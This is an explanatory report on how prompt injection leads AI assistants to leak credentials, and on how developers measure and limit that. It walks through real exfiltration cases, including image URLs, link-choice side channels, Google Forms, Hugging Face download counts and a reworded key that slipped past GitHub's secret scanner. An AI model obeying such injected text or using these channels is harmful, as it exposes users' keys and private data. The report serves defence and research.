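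The conclusion is less certain for the strongest current models. Ye and colleagues used their probes on four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the sources of text more clearly. Memorisation can also be useful in practice if a developer trains the model on enough different attacks. How often the model resists a determined attacker is then more informative than why it refuses.

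### What the ChatGPT test adds

Rahman and Kim also tested ChatGPT itself. They gave it an invented secret in conversation and asked it to summarise pages containing reworded attacks, including some that had worked every time on gpt-4o. ChatGPT kept the secret in all 48 valid trials. With so few trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4%.

This result shows that tests of a model on its own may not predict how a finished product behaves. It does not show that the model had learned to refuse, because ChatGPT may have used a different model, a filter on web pages or stricter standing instructions, and the researchers could not tell which of these explained the result. They also counted a leak only if the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, because they had not connected a tool that could send data elsewhere.

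Rahman and Kim's original experiment was also limited to the two OpenAI models and small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The assistant took a single step, so it could not reconsider after an error, and the attacker could not spread the theft over several actions. A multi-step assistant could therefore be safer or less safe than the one they tested.

### Where the strongest models stand

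The largest test that no single developer controlled is a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The competition was not fully independent of the industry, since staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the report. Staff of British and American government institutes also contributed as co-authors.

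Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios. They selected 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models, with goals that included stealing private data, destroying data and making payments. Anthropic published results in July 2026 in the system card, or safety test report, for Claude Opus 5. The card also covers attacks on coding assistants by Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from earlier attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for web browsing.

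| Model | Type of attack | Attempts | Success rate | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Off |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 3.1% | Any in the public service |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Any in the public service |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Any in the public service |
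| Claude Opus 5 | Shade, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | Off |
| Claude Opus 5 | Shade, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios | On |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | 129 scenarios | 3.7% | Off |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% | On |

The coding figures are for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning turned on. Under the same conditions and without extra safeguards, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed in 7.03% of attempts and in 23 scenarios. Opus 5's large improvement would be hard to explain if training only taught a model to recognise a few known phrases.

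Anthropic ran and published the comparison with other companies' models, so it has an interest in the result. But it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the others may have had some, which if anything favoured the competitors. The coding test was easier on Claude Opus 5 than the word "adaptive" suggests, because Shade had practised on older models in the same scenarios before attacking it. An attacker who could practise on Claude Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot practise on a company's actual assistant, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

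Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on September 22, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant overall. The system card also cautions about malicious instructions, so developers should not assume that the model is safer in every situation. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages as one area where the model behaves differently from Claude Opus 5. A developer whose users often paste in strangers' emails should test that case separately.

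OpenAI and Google had disclosed much less by the middle of 2026. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in June and found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks against its connections to outside services. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared in the Gray Swan benchmark, but Anthropic warns against comparing that model's score with the others, because the competition that supplied the attacks had included it. Buyers therefore had no comparable figures for the three companies' assistants.

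A model that resists attacks in one kind of work may not resist them in another. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

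Part of the improvement in products comes from safeguards outside the model. In browser tests that gave the attacker 100 attempts in each environment, Anthropic found that new safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. A developer who uses the model without those safeguards should plan for the 8.0% rate.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that developers cannot prevent prompt injection in general but are getting better at blocking it in specific cases. The published figures support this and are a good reason to prefer a more resistant model, but they do not guarantee that a model will refuse the next attack.

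### Why a low rate may still be too high

A thief needs only one success. A user who gets a poor summary can ask for another, but a leaked key stays useful to the thief until somebody cancels it. The attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Claude Opus 5's benchmark rate of 0.2%, that chance reaches 1% after five attempts and 50% after about 350.

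Real attempts are not independent, so the formula usually overstates the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula predicts about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and extra attempts at a hard one achieve little. GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern, with a measured rate of 20.0% after 15 attempts, compared with a predicted 38%.

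The unevenness also means that an average can hide a weak spot. With safeguards on, 0.18% of the 8,000 coding attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, or about 14. All the successes were in 4 of the 40 scenarios, so the success rate in those four was about 1.8%. A company whose assistant does similar work to one of them faces the higher rate, and may not know this until it runs its own tests.

A single injection attempt with a 0.2% success rate is about 20 times as likely to work as all the guesses NIST allows at a six-digit one-time code combined. An assistant has no equivalent limit unless the harness detects and counts failed injections. The comparison is rough because the benchmark covers several kinds of harm, and its rate for credential theft alone could be higher or lower.

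An attacker can also reach many assistants with one page. Suppose 50,000 people ask their assistants about a recipe, and each assistant reads the same planted text while holding a credential. A leak rate of 0.2% would produce 100 stolen credentials. If the assistants all use the same model, the total could be close to zero or far above 100, because some wordings may nearly always fail and others nearly always work. The attacker can publish several pages with different wordings and keep the one that works.

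Whether 0.2% is acceptable depends on the credential. For a test key with a five-dollar spending limit, it may be a sensible risk in return for a useful assistant. For a token that can publish software to millions of computers, as Cline's could, even a much lower rate would be hard to justify, because cancelling the token afterwards would not undo the damage.

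## How a secret leaves, and how leaks are blocked or noticed

Since no model refuses every injection, a developer also has to consider how to keep a key from reaching the attacker after the assistant has read it. Willison thinks the exit channels are generally the easiest part of his trifecta to remove, but a credential is small enough to leave through a channel that carries very little data. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits of information, and a random 40-character key made of letters and digits contains about 238.

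### Direct web requests

The simplest way to send out stolen data is to put it in the web address of a request to the attacker's server, as in the thefts from Cursor and 1Password. In 2025, Claude Code's harness had a list of "safe" commands that it ran without asking the user. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) explains that the list was too broad, so injected text could make the assistant read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

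A harness can also refuse to open any address that the model has composed. In the ordinary chat product, Claude's web_fetch tool opens only exact addresses that the user typed or that the search tool returned. Even if Claude follows planted instructions to add a password to the end of an address, the harness blocks the request because the address is new.

Ayush Paul found a gap in this rule, which Willison described in July 2026. The tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site that offered the assistant many links at each step, so that each choice revealed part of the stolen data to the site. In his demonstration, Claude gave away the user's name, home city and employer. No single address contained the stolen data, so a filter that searched addresses for it would have found nothing.

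A choice among *n* links reveals at most log₂ *n* bits. With 26 links on each page, an assistant could leak a six-digit code in five choices and the 40-character key in 51.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem, and it paid no bounty. It fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages. As a result, Claude cannot open a report that an article cites unless the user supplies the address or the search tool finds it.

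### Images that load automatically

An image in an answer can send data out without a click, as in Rehberger's tic-tac-toe GPT. A website can limit this with a content security policy, a set of rules telling the browser which sites it may load images and other content from. A stricter product shows no outside images, but its users must then open each map, chart or product photograph themselves to see it.

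The image can also load outside the chat window. In May 2026, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Although the message went only to the user, opening it could load an image from an outside server and leak download links to the user's OneDrive files. The links worked for anyone who had them, so they were bearer credentials. Willison mentions no fix in his note.

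File previews need the same protection. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes SneakPeek, a flaw that the security company Noma Labs demonstrated in Claude Code's desktop app. If a user asked Claude to review a web page file in a stranger's project, a script in the file could read private keys and access tokens from the computer and send them out. The preview had three protections, which were a content security policy, a barrier around the displayed page, and a filter on its requests. The app did not apply the policy to large files, and Noma found ways past the other two protections. Noma then found a way around Anthropic's first patch, but Anthropic has since released a full fix.

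The script didn't need the model's cooperation beyond displaying the file, so training the model to refuse injections would not have fixed SneakPeek.

### How a destination allow-list works

A destination allow-list names the places data may go and blocks everything else. Suppose Ines's coding assistant needs to reach only the maps company, the package registry and GitHub. A component outside the assistant's sandbox receives each outgoing request, reads the host name (the part of the address that identifies the server), and forwards the request only if that name is on the list. It must check again after every redirect, which Copilot Studio failed to do.

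A content filter instead looks for the secret in the outgoing data. In Rahman and Kim's laboratory tests, an allow-list blocked every leak by construction. When the injected page asked for the secret in various forms, a filter that searched for the exact secret reduced the leak rate only from 56.7% to 50.0%. A filter that reversed the alterations its designers had expected stopped all of those leaks, but with three unexpected alterations the leak rate was 33.3%, the same as with no filter.

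The attacker has the advantage against a content filter because the model can rewrite a key in many ways, and the filter's designer has to anticipate them. An allow-list of destinations doesn't depend on recognising the key. However the attacker disguises the key, it has to reach somewhere the attacker can read it, and the defender decides where the assistant can send data.

An assistant restricted to a fixed list of sites can't visit a useful new one until somebody adds it. Ines may accept this for a coding assistant that uses three services, but a research assistant has to read unfamiliar sites and would be much less useful. Rahman and Kim did not measure how much real work an assistant could do with a fixed list.

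One suggestion for work that needs open access is to mark the secret when it enters the context and block any output derived from it, whatever its form. This is hard with a language model because each output depends on the whole context. A strict version might block almost everything the assistant wrote after seeing a key.

### Permitted sites that accept data from anyone

An allow-list can fail even when it works as designed. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published on January 12, 2026, demonstrates this with the email app Superhuman. Its content security policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed them from Google's document service. That service also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and read the responses.

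The researchers put an email containing an injection in a test inbox and asked the assistant to summarise the past hour's mail. The assistant wrote an image address that submitted the contents of other emails to the researchers' form, and the browser sent them when it tried to load the image. The user did not have to open the planted email. One answer leaked the full contents of several emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40. The emails contained financial, legal and medical information, and a sign-in code in the same inbox could have leaked the same way.

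The policy could check that the server belonged to Google, but not which of Google's customers would receive the data. It also didn't block every way to leak data, because the assistant could open any web address while searching for information. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on December 8, 2025, three days after PromptArmor's first report. It issued its first patch the next day and the last on January 11.

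The Google Forms route later worked against OpenAI's Codex, according to PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*. The leaked test emails included security notifications. PromptArmor reported the flaw on April 21, 2026, and published its findings a month later, saying OpenAI had fixed it.

Researchers have demonstrated similar leaks through other permitted sites. The earliest case here is an attack on Google's chatbot that Willison described in *Hacking Google Bard* (2023).

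| Product | Permitted destination | How an outsider could get the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, 2023 | Google's own domains | Anyone could run a program on one of them. | Google said it had fixed the flaw. |
| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | A domain whose registration had expired | The researchers registered it themselves. | Fixed |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic's API | The assistant uploaded files to the attacker's Anthropic account. | Willison mentions no fix. |
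| Claude Code, June 2026 | Hugging Face | The attacker could read download counts. | Fixed |

In the Claude Cowork attack, the injected text supplied the attacker's API key. The upload was therefore an authorised request to a permitted server, but it went to the attacker's account.

The Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-54316, is the last of those Meged found in the assistant's GitHub pipeline. The tool for reading web pages was pre-approved to open anything on Hugging Face. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of the flaw, this approval applied even if the user had restricted the assistant's tools. Anyone can publish files on Hugging Face, which counts each file's downloads. Injected text could make the assistant request certain files belonging to the attacker, who could then work out the stolen data from the counts.

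The assistant only had to read from the site, so a rule against uploads would not have stopped this leak. The flaw was present from version 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. MITRE's record rates its severity as medium, at 6.0 out of 10. On June 23, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

A safer list would permit particular pages or accounts instead of a whole site. Encryption normally hides everything after the host name from a network filter, so the tool making the request would have to check the page or account. Users would also have to approve more pages, including harmless ones on sites they already use. Even a narrow list needs regular review, because a domain can expire and pass to a new owner. Salesforce corrected its list and added a control that stops its assistant from producing links to untrusted sites.

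### Comments, commits and logs

An allow-list offers little protection if the assistant's job is to publish on a permitted site. Assistants have leaked keys through GitHub comments and, in the Ghostcommit demonstration, through source code. Microsoft (2026) notes that a public project's pipeline settings are also public, so an attacker can check in advance which routes are available for sending out a secret. In Microsoft's test of Claude Code Action, those routes could include a web request, an issue comment and, if the project had turned on full output, the job's log.

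A project can leave full output turned off, but contributors then have less information when a job fails. Checking the assistant's comments and code before publication takes away some of the speed that made it attractive, especially if a person checks every reply.

Microsoft also found real attempts to plant injections in public projects. In one, someone working in a copy of a large documentation project filed what looked like a feature request. In response, the project's assistant proposed a change that would have added a hidden script to a page. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the script would have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test which injections worked.

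That attack did not require the assistant to hold a secret, because the tokens would have left later from the visitors' browsers. Restricting the assistant's own network access would therefore not have stopped the theft. The project needed to review the proposed page and limit what scripts on its website could do.

Microsoft recommends that a pipeline assistant never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with outsiders. The third item is broader than Willison's, which covers only sending data out. The rule is very restrictive for an assistant that answers strangers' questions using private records, since it would have to give up one of those functions. The rule also might not have prevented the documentation attack, which needed untrusted input and the ability to propose changes, but no secrets.

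### Secret scanners

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials. Many companies begin all their own keys with a fixed prefix, and GitHub uses such patterns to hide keys in issues, pull requests and logs.

In its laboratory test, Microsoft used an injection that presented the theft as a compliance review and made Claude alter the API key slightly before printing it. GitHub's scanner did not recognise the altered key, though an attacker could easily have restored it. Microsoft says the change also made the model less likely to refuse, because the text no longer looked like an API key. On May 5, 2026, six days after Microsoft reported the problem, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks access to the file containing the key but does not improve GitHub's scanner.

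Scanners are more useful for accidental leaks, in which nobody tries to disguise the key, but those that check source code and its history often miss keys that appear only in the published package. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, from bdtechtalks, reports that the security company Lakera searched about 46,500 software packages on npm and found 428 that included Claude Code's local settings file, which can contain passwords from approved commands. Of those files, 33 contained live credentials.

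Scanners detect one-time codes poorly because the codes have no distinctive pattern. A filter that blocked every six-digit number would stop many codes, but also order numbers, prices and some dates. Looser patterns for longer keys also produce false matches, since file identifiers and other random strings can look like credentials. A scanner that searches text after publication, like Google's metadata alert, may report a leak only after someone has used the key.

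### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake one that unlocks nothing. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use or repeat it, so its appearance in an assistant's output suggests a theft. A company can also watch for attempts to sign in with it, which would reveal a leak that its text filters missed.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested canaries as part of a system for detecting credential theft. They used statistical patterns from real credentials to make convincing fakes. If an assistant's context contains *m* real credentials and *k* canaries, and an attacker who can't tell them apart takes one at random, the chance of detection is

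*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*),

where *β* is the chance that the detector misses a leaked canary. With one real key, four canaries and a miss rate of 1%, the result is about 79%. If the attacker can tell which key the assistant's tools use, the chance falls towards zero.

A detector that searched the model's output for canaries caught 30% of the attacks in the main test and reportedly raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. But an attacker can disguise a canary as easily as a real key, so this detector has the same weakness as other text filters.

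### Reading the model's internal activity

Chauhan and Revankar also tried to detect the theft before the model wrote anything. Like Ye and colleagues, they trained a probe on the model's internal activity. They applied it at the end of the prompt, because by then the model has processed both the credential and the injected text. In the models they tested, the activity at the credential's position cannot reflect text that comes after it.

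The probe compares this reading with the model's activity on 500 harmless prompts. In each of eight late layers of the network, it calculates

*D* = √( Σⱼ (*z*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)² / (*σ*ⱼ² + *λ*) ),

where *z*ⱼ is one component of the current activity, *μ*ⱼ and *σ*ⱼ² are that component's mean and variance on the harmless prompts, and *λ* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A large *D* means that the activity is unusual. A small neural network combines the eight distances and decides whether to raise an alarm.

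On Qwen-7B, an open model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998, meaning that a randomly chosen attack would receive a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. It raised false alarms on 15 of the 1,000 harmless prompts. The probe also did well on altered forms of the secret that had not appeared in its training, because it does not depend on what the model eventually writes.

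The researchers warn that this was a controlled test. They knew where the credentials were in each prompt and used this to choose where to take the readings. The next table shows their results on a mixture of public prompt injection tests, excluding the prompts used to train the probe.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Canary text detector | 30% | 0% |
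| Canary detector and incoming-text filter | 82% | 15% |
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full system | 94% | 1.8% |
| Full system without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |

The last row matters to developers who use a closed model through its provider's API, because they can't see the model's internal activity, so they can't run the probe themselves.

A false-alarm rate of 1.8% can still block a lot of legitimate work. Suppose an assistant handles a million requests and 100 contain attacks. At the measured rates, the full system would catch 94 attacks and flag about 18,000 harmless requests, or roughly 190 for every attack caught. Blocking all of them would annoy many users, and reviewing them would take a large staff. Asking for confirmation only when a flagged request involves both a valuable credential and an exit channel would be more practical.

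### Counting small leaks over a conversation

An attacker can try to avoid detection by extracting a key a little at a time, so that each reply reveals too little to look suspicious. Chauhan and Revankar's third detector keeps a running total of how much the conversation has revealed.

After each reply, the detector estimates how strongly the text points to the real secret rather than to 16 decoys, converts that estimate to bits, and adds it to a running total. The system removes suspicious text when the total reaches 90% of a set limit and blocks the reply at 100%. The limit was 10 bits in the main test.

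One reply can add at most log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, because there are only 17 possibilities to compare. Even if the first reply contains the whole key, the total cannot reach 10 bits until the third, so the other detectors have to catch large leaks.

The researchers tested the running total on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, with four to eight leak attempts in each. It caught 90% of the conversations, compared with 12% for a filter that judged each turn separately. The per-turn filter wrongly blocked 4% of harmless material, while the running total blocked none. However, the running total typically did not act until about the ninth turn, when some of the secret might already have leaked.

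The detector missed conversations in which the leaks came early and the session ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also start a new session to reset the total. Keeping the total across sessions would close that gap, but a long-term user might eventually reach the limit through small errors in the estimates. The test was too small, and its conversations too artificial, to show how often that would happen.

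The most serious limitation is that the system does not monitor credentials in tool-call arguments. In many published attacks, the assistant sent the secret in these arguments, for instance in the address of a web page it opened. Chauhan and Revankar recommend checking the arguments for canaries and adding them to the running total before the harness makes the call. This check would still miss an attack like Zenity's, in which the Slack code never passed through the model.

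## Keeping credentials out of the assistant's reach

An assistant cannot disclose a credential it has never held, however an attacker words the injection and whatever channels are open for sending data out. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on a filter.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) attributes the usual failure to an assistant's ability to both use and reveal the same bearer credential. Its prototype keeps the credential in a trusted program on the same machine and gives the assistant only the right to request certain actions, a right much like one of Hardy's capabilities.

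However, an attacker may not need to steal a credential. Suppose Ines's assistant has no GitHub token but can ask a trusted program to carry out GitHub actions for her. Injected text could still make the assistant delete her work or copy a private file into a public project. It could also make the assistant create a new credential, such as a sharing link, and leak it. If an assistant can read an inbox, hiding the inbox's token from it does not hide the verification codes in the emails.

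Keeping the token from the assistant still limits an attacker. A stolen token works from any machine until it expires or somebody cancels it. Without the token, the attacker has to keep steering the assistant, and every action passes through software that Ines can restrict.

### How a credential broker works

The trusted program in this example is a credential broker. If Ines used one for her map key, a request would go through five steps.

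1. Ines gives the broker the key, the maps company's address and the place in a request where the company expects the key.
2. The assistant writes a request for a map of the harbour. It names the "maps" connection and leaves out the key.
3. The broker compares the request's destination with the address Ines stored. If they differ, it does not add the key.
4. If they match, the broker adds the key and sends the request.
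5. The company returns the map, and the broker passes it to the assistant.

If injected text sends the request to the attacker's server instead, the request arrives without a key. The broker has to check the destination again after every redirect, as with an allow-list. It should also remove the key from replies, because some services quote the whole request in an error message, as Daniel's weather service did.

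*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for assistants in healthcare. Each assistant runs in a container, and a second container beside it holds the keys. An attacker who takes over the assistant can send requests through the broker but can't read the keys. The broker also limits how often the assistant sends requests, where they go and how large they are. An audit of the existing assistants had found keys in shell settings, .env files and configuration files that any account on the machine could read.

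Brokers are not yet in routine use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that developers still have no standard practices for handling assistants' secrets and improvise instead.

### A test of one broker

Kenney and colleagues tested a commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. All five work for Corvic, the product's maker, and ran the tests in their own account. They divide a credential's exposure into five stages.

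| Stage | What happens | With a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Someone puts a reusable secret in a message, file or tool definition. | Avoidable |
| Propagation | Histories, logs, memory and generated code copy the secret. | Avoidable |
| Trigger | An injection or an ordinary error makes the model disclose or misuse it. | Misuse remains possible |
| Execution | A service accepts the token and carries out the action. | Remains possible |
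| Persistence | A thief keeps using a long-lived token elsewhere. | Remains possible if the token leaks another way |

The first two stages disappear only if people stop pasting keys into the conversation, so Kenney and colleagues recommend detecting pasted keys and offering the user a quick way to set up a connection instead.

In each of two experiments, the researchers gave sandboxed code access to one connection and ran a fixed set of probes, having written down the expected result of each in advance. In one experiment, the code requested the identity of the account it was using from GitHub without supplying a token. GitHub returned the identity, which showed that the vault had added the token.

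Across both experiments, the researchers found no credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in the 12 common file locations they checked. They sent requests to three public services that repeat whatever they receive, and no token appeared in the replies. OpenAI's API reported missing authentication even while the GitHub connection was active, so the vault had not sent the GitHub token there. Requests to the metadata services of AWS and Google Cloud timed out. All 16 probes had the expected security result.

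In the other experiment, the vault was configured to send the economic-data service's key in a header, but the service expected it in the web address, so the connection failed. The researchers count this as a secure failure, but the search for leaks is less informative here because the broker never added a working credential. It did so only for the GitHub connection. A broken connection is also risky because a user in a hurry may paste the key into the chat.

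The researchers then scored eight risks with and without the vault. Each score is the risk's likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
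| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Incorrectly configured connection | 9 | 6 |

Kenney and colleagues say that excessive permissions and indirect injection improved least. By their scores, incorrect configuration fell by fewer points than either, but those two risks have the highest remaining scores. Excessive permissions remain a risk because a token that can delete a project can still delete it when a broker supplies the token.

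These scores are the researchers' judgements, and none of the probes tested whether a model would follow an injection. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run a benchmark such as AgentDojo against an assistant with a vault. They also did not test redirects, browser tools or a hostile service at an approved address. The 16 results are good evidence that this broker can keep a key out of a sandbox, but only weak evidence of how much harm an attacker could do through the broker.

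A broker also stores many keys in one place, and the researchers did not check how the vault encrypts them or keeps each customer's keys separate. They cite an incident in June 2024, when Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications. Hugging Face advised those users to replace their credentials, although its disclosure did not establish that every secret had been stolen or used.

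### Removing secrets before work starts

If a task needs a credential only during setup, the harness can delete the credential before the model starts. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how Codex does this on OpenAI's machines. A setup script can use stored secrets, for example to download a company's private software packages. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the assistant, whose internet access is off by default.

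This removal covers only values that the user has stored as secrets. Ordinary environment variables remain available throughout the task, so the assistant can still read a key saved as one by mistake. A set-up script could also leave a key in a file. Codex keeps a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and on business plans everyone with access to the environment shares that copy, so the key could reach a colleague's session.

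Ines's assistant could build her website under this arrangement but could not test a live map. 1Password offers a different one for Codex, which lets the assistant list and manage the names of variables but never receive their values. The application gets the values when it runs. Seeing the names would be enough for the assistant to find the one Ines misspelt. But if the assistant can also edit and run the application, injected text might make it add a line that prints the key.

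### Proxies outside the sandbox

When the assistant needs a service throughout its work, the harness can send its requests through a proxy, a program that forwards traffic, and let the proxy act as the broker. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a proxy in the cloud version of Claude Code. The sandbox contains a credential that works only with the proxy. When Claude tries to upload code, the proxy verifies this credential, checks that the upload is going to the permitted branch (a separate line of work within a project), and adds the real GitHub token to the request.

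The check on the branch limits what a misled assistant can do as well as what it can reveal. Someone who stole the special credential would also have to reach the proxy to use it, and could then upload only to that branch.

Docker, whose software runs containers, gives the sandbox a placeholder instead of the key. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the host computer can fetch the real value from 1Password or AWS when the proxy needs it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends a broker and warns that moving a key from a secrets manager into the sandbox still exposes it. OpenAI's design leaves one key readable in the sandbox, but that key can only connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service.

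Encryption makes proxies harder to set up, because a proxy can't add a key to a request that is already encrypted. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment gives two solutions. The developer can write a tool that takes the assistant's instructions and sends the authenticated request from outside the sandbox, but each service may need its own tool. Alternatively, the proxy can decrypt each request, add the key and encrypt it again. This works with any web service, but the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly.

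The decrypting proxy also sees the content of every request, so the developer has to protect it as carefully as the keys.

### Handing the login page to the user

Many websites offer no API for a broker to use, so the assistant has to work in a signed-in browser. Since August 25, 2026, ChatGPT Work, a mode of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks, has been able to show the user a site's login screen. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user enters the password and any security code there, and the model never receives them. ChatGPT then continues the task in a browser on OpenAI's machines.

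The design was unreliable at first. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer could not get it to work in Safari on a Mac. Some sites blocked the login, and the screen sometimes froze when the reviewer had to take over. It worked better on an iPhone, although one site made the reviewer pass several tests meant to block bots. Repeated problems like these may tempt users to type their passwords into the chat, which OpenAI advises against.

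A password manager can fill in the login instead. In 1Password's integration with Claude, the assistant names the site it needs, and 1Password asks the user for approval in its desktop app. 1Password's browser extension then fills in the login only if the page matches the address saved with the password. Claude stops reading the page during this step, and if the login fails, the extension clears the form before Claude resumes reading. The extension discards its copy of the credentials when the session ends, or after nine hours at most.

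The match is useful because software compares the addresses, regardless of how convincing the page looks. With ChatGPT Work, a second model checks for signs of phishing, but the user still decides whether to type the password. Google's Chrome also gives its assistant no access to stored passwords and asks the user before signing in (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

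All three designs protect the password but leave the assistant signed in to the account. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk and says that the assistant's own safeguards govern what it does once signed in. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome used an open Gmail session and didn't need the password, so a safer login page would not have stopped it. ChatGPT Work may also keep the user signed in for later tasks. OpenAI lets users delete the browser data that keeps them signed in, for one site or all sites, and doing so after a sensitive task is worth having to sign in again.

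### Separating the planner from the reader

A developer can also keep the secret away from the part of the assistant that processes untrusted text. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone and enforces rules on data whenever the assistant calls a tool. Rahman and Kim built a simplified version in which a planner has the secret and makes the tool call. Only a separate reader, which has no access to the secret, processes the web page and summarises it.

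Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise a page and email the summary to her brother. The planner chooses those steps before any model reads the page. An injection in the page could make the summary false or put a dangerous link in it, but could not change the recipient or make the planner add a password to the message.

In Rahman and Kim's laboratory test, Llama 3.1 8B leaked the secret in 21.2% of trials with the reworded attacks and no defence. When the only defence was a label marking the page as untrusted input, the model leaked the secret in 38.8% of trials. The researchers do not conclude that labelling increased leaks, because their results varied considerably between runs. With separate reader and planner roles, there were no leaks in 80 trials of the reworded attacks. The design nearly guarantees this, since the reader has no secret to reveal. The paper also mentions one slip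 by the planner in 100 trials, but it reports no leaks in its 100 trials of the plain attacks and doesn't reconcile the two figures.

The assistant completed 9 of 10 harmless summaries, which Rahman and Kim report as 90% usefulness. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Summarising is also an easy case because the steps don't depend on the page's contents. If Maria asks the assistant to read an organiser's email and do whatever is necessary to register her, the planner can't choose the steps without information from the email. Rahman and Kim note that CaMeL's developers report a much larger loss of usefulness on such tasks.

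Chrome makes a compromise, partly inspired by CaMeL. Its planner reads web pages and can change its plan, so the assistant can handle Maria's registration. A second model checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Parker says the planner remains inherently vulnerable to injection, so Maria's protection depends on the second model recognising a bad action from limited information.

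### Limiting what a stolen credential is worth

Some credentials will leak despite all this, so it matters what a thief can do with one. Let *L* be the credential's lifetime, *a* its age when the thief takes it, and *D* the time between the theft and its cancellation. The thief can use it for

min(*L* − *a*, *D*).

Suppose a bicycle-repair cooperative uses an assistant to write a weekly report from the cooperative's 8,000 repair records. The same database contains customers' addresses and the payroll. The next table compares two credentials the cooperative could give the assistant, assuming that an attacker steals the credential and that staff discover the theft and cancel the credential after three days.

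| | 90-day administrator key | 15-minute read-only token for repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Age when stolen | 10 days | 5 minutes |
| Time left if nobody notices | 80 days | 10 minutes |
| Time the thief actually has | 3 days | 10 minutes |
| Data the thief can read | Everything | Repair records |
| Changes the thief can make | Any, including creating new keys | None |
| What remains afterwards | Copied data, altered records and any new keys | Copied repair records |

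Because the token is short-lived, the thief's access ends even if the cooperative never notices the theft. The short lifetime doesn't protect the repair records, because at 20 records a second the thief could copy all 8,000 in less than seven minutes. The payroll is safe because the token never gave access to it, and it would be just as safe if the token were a read-only one for repairs that lasted 90 days.

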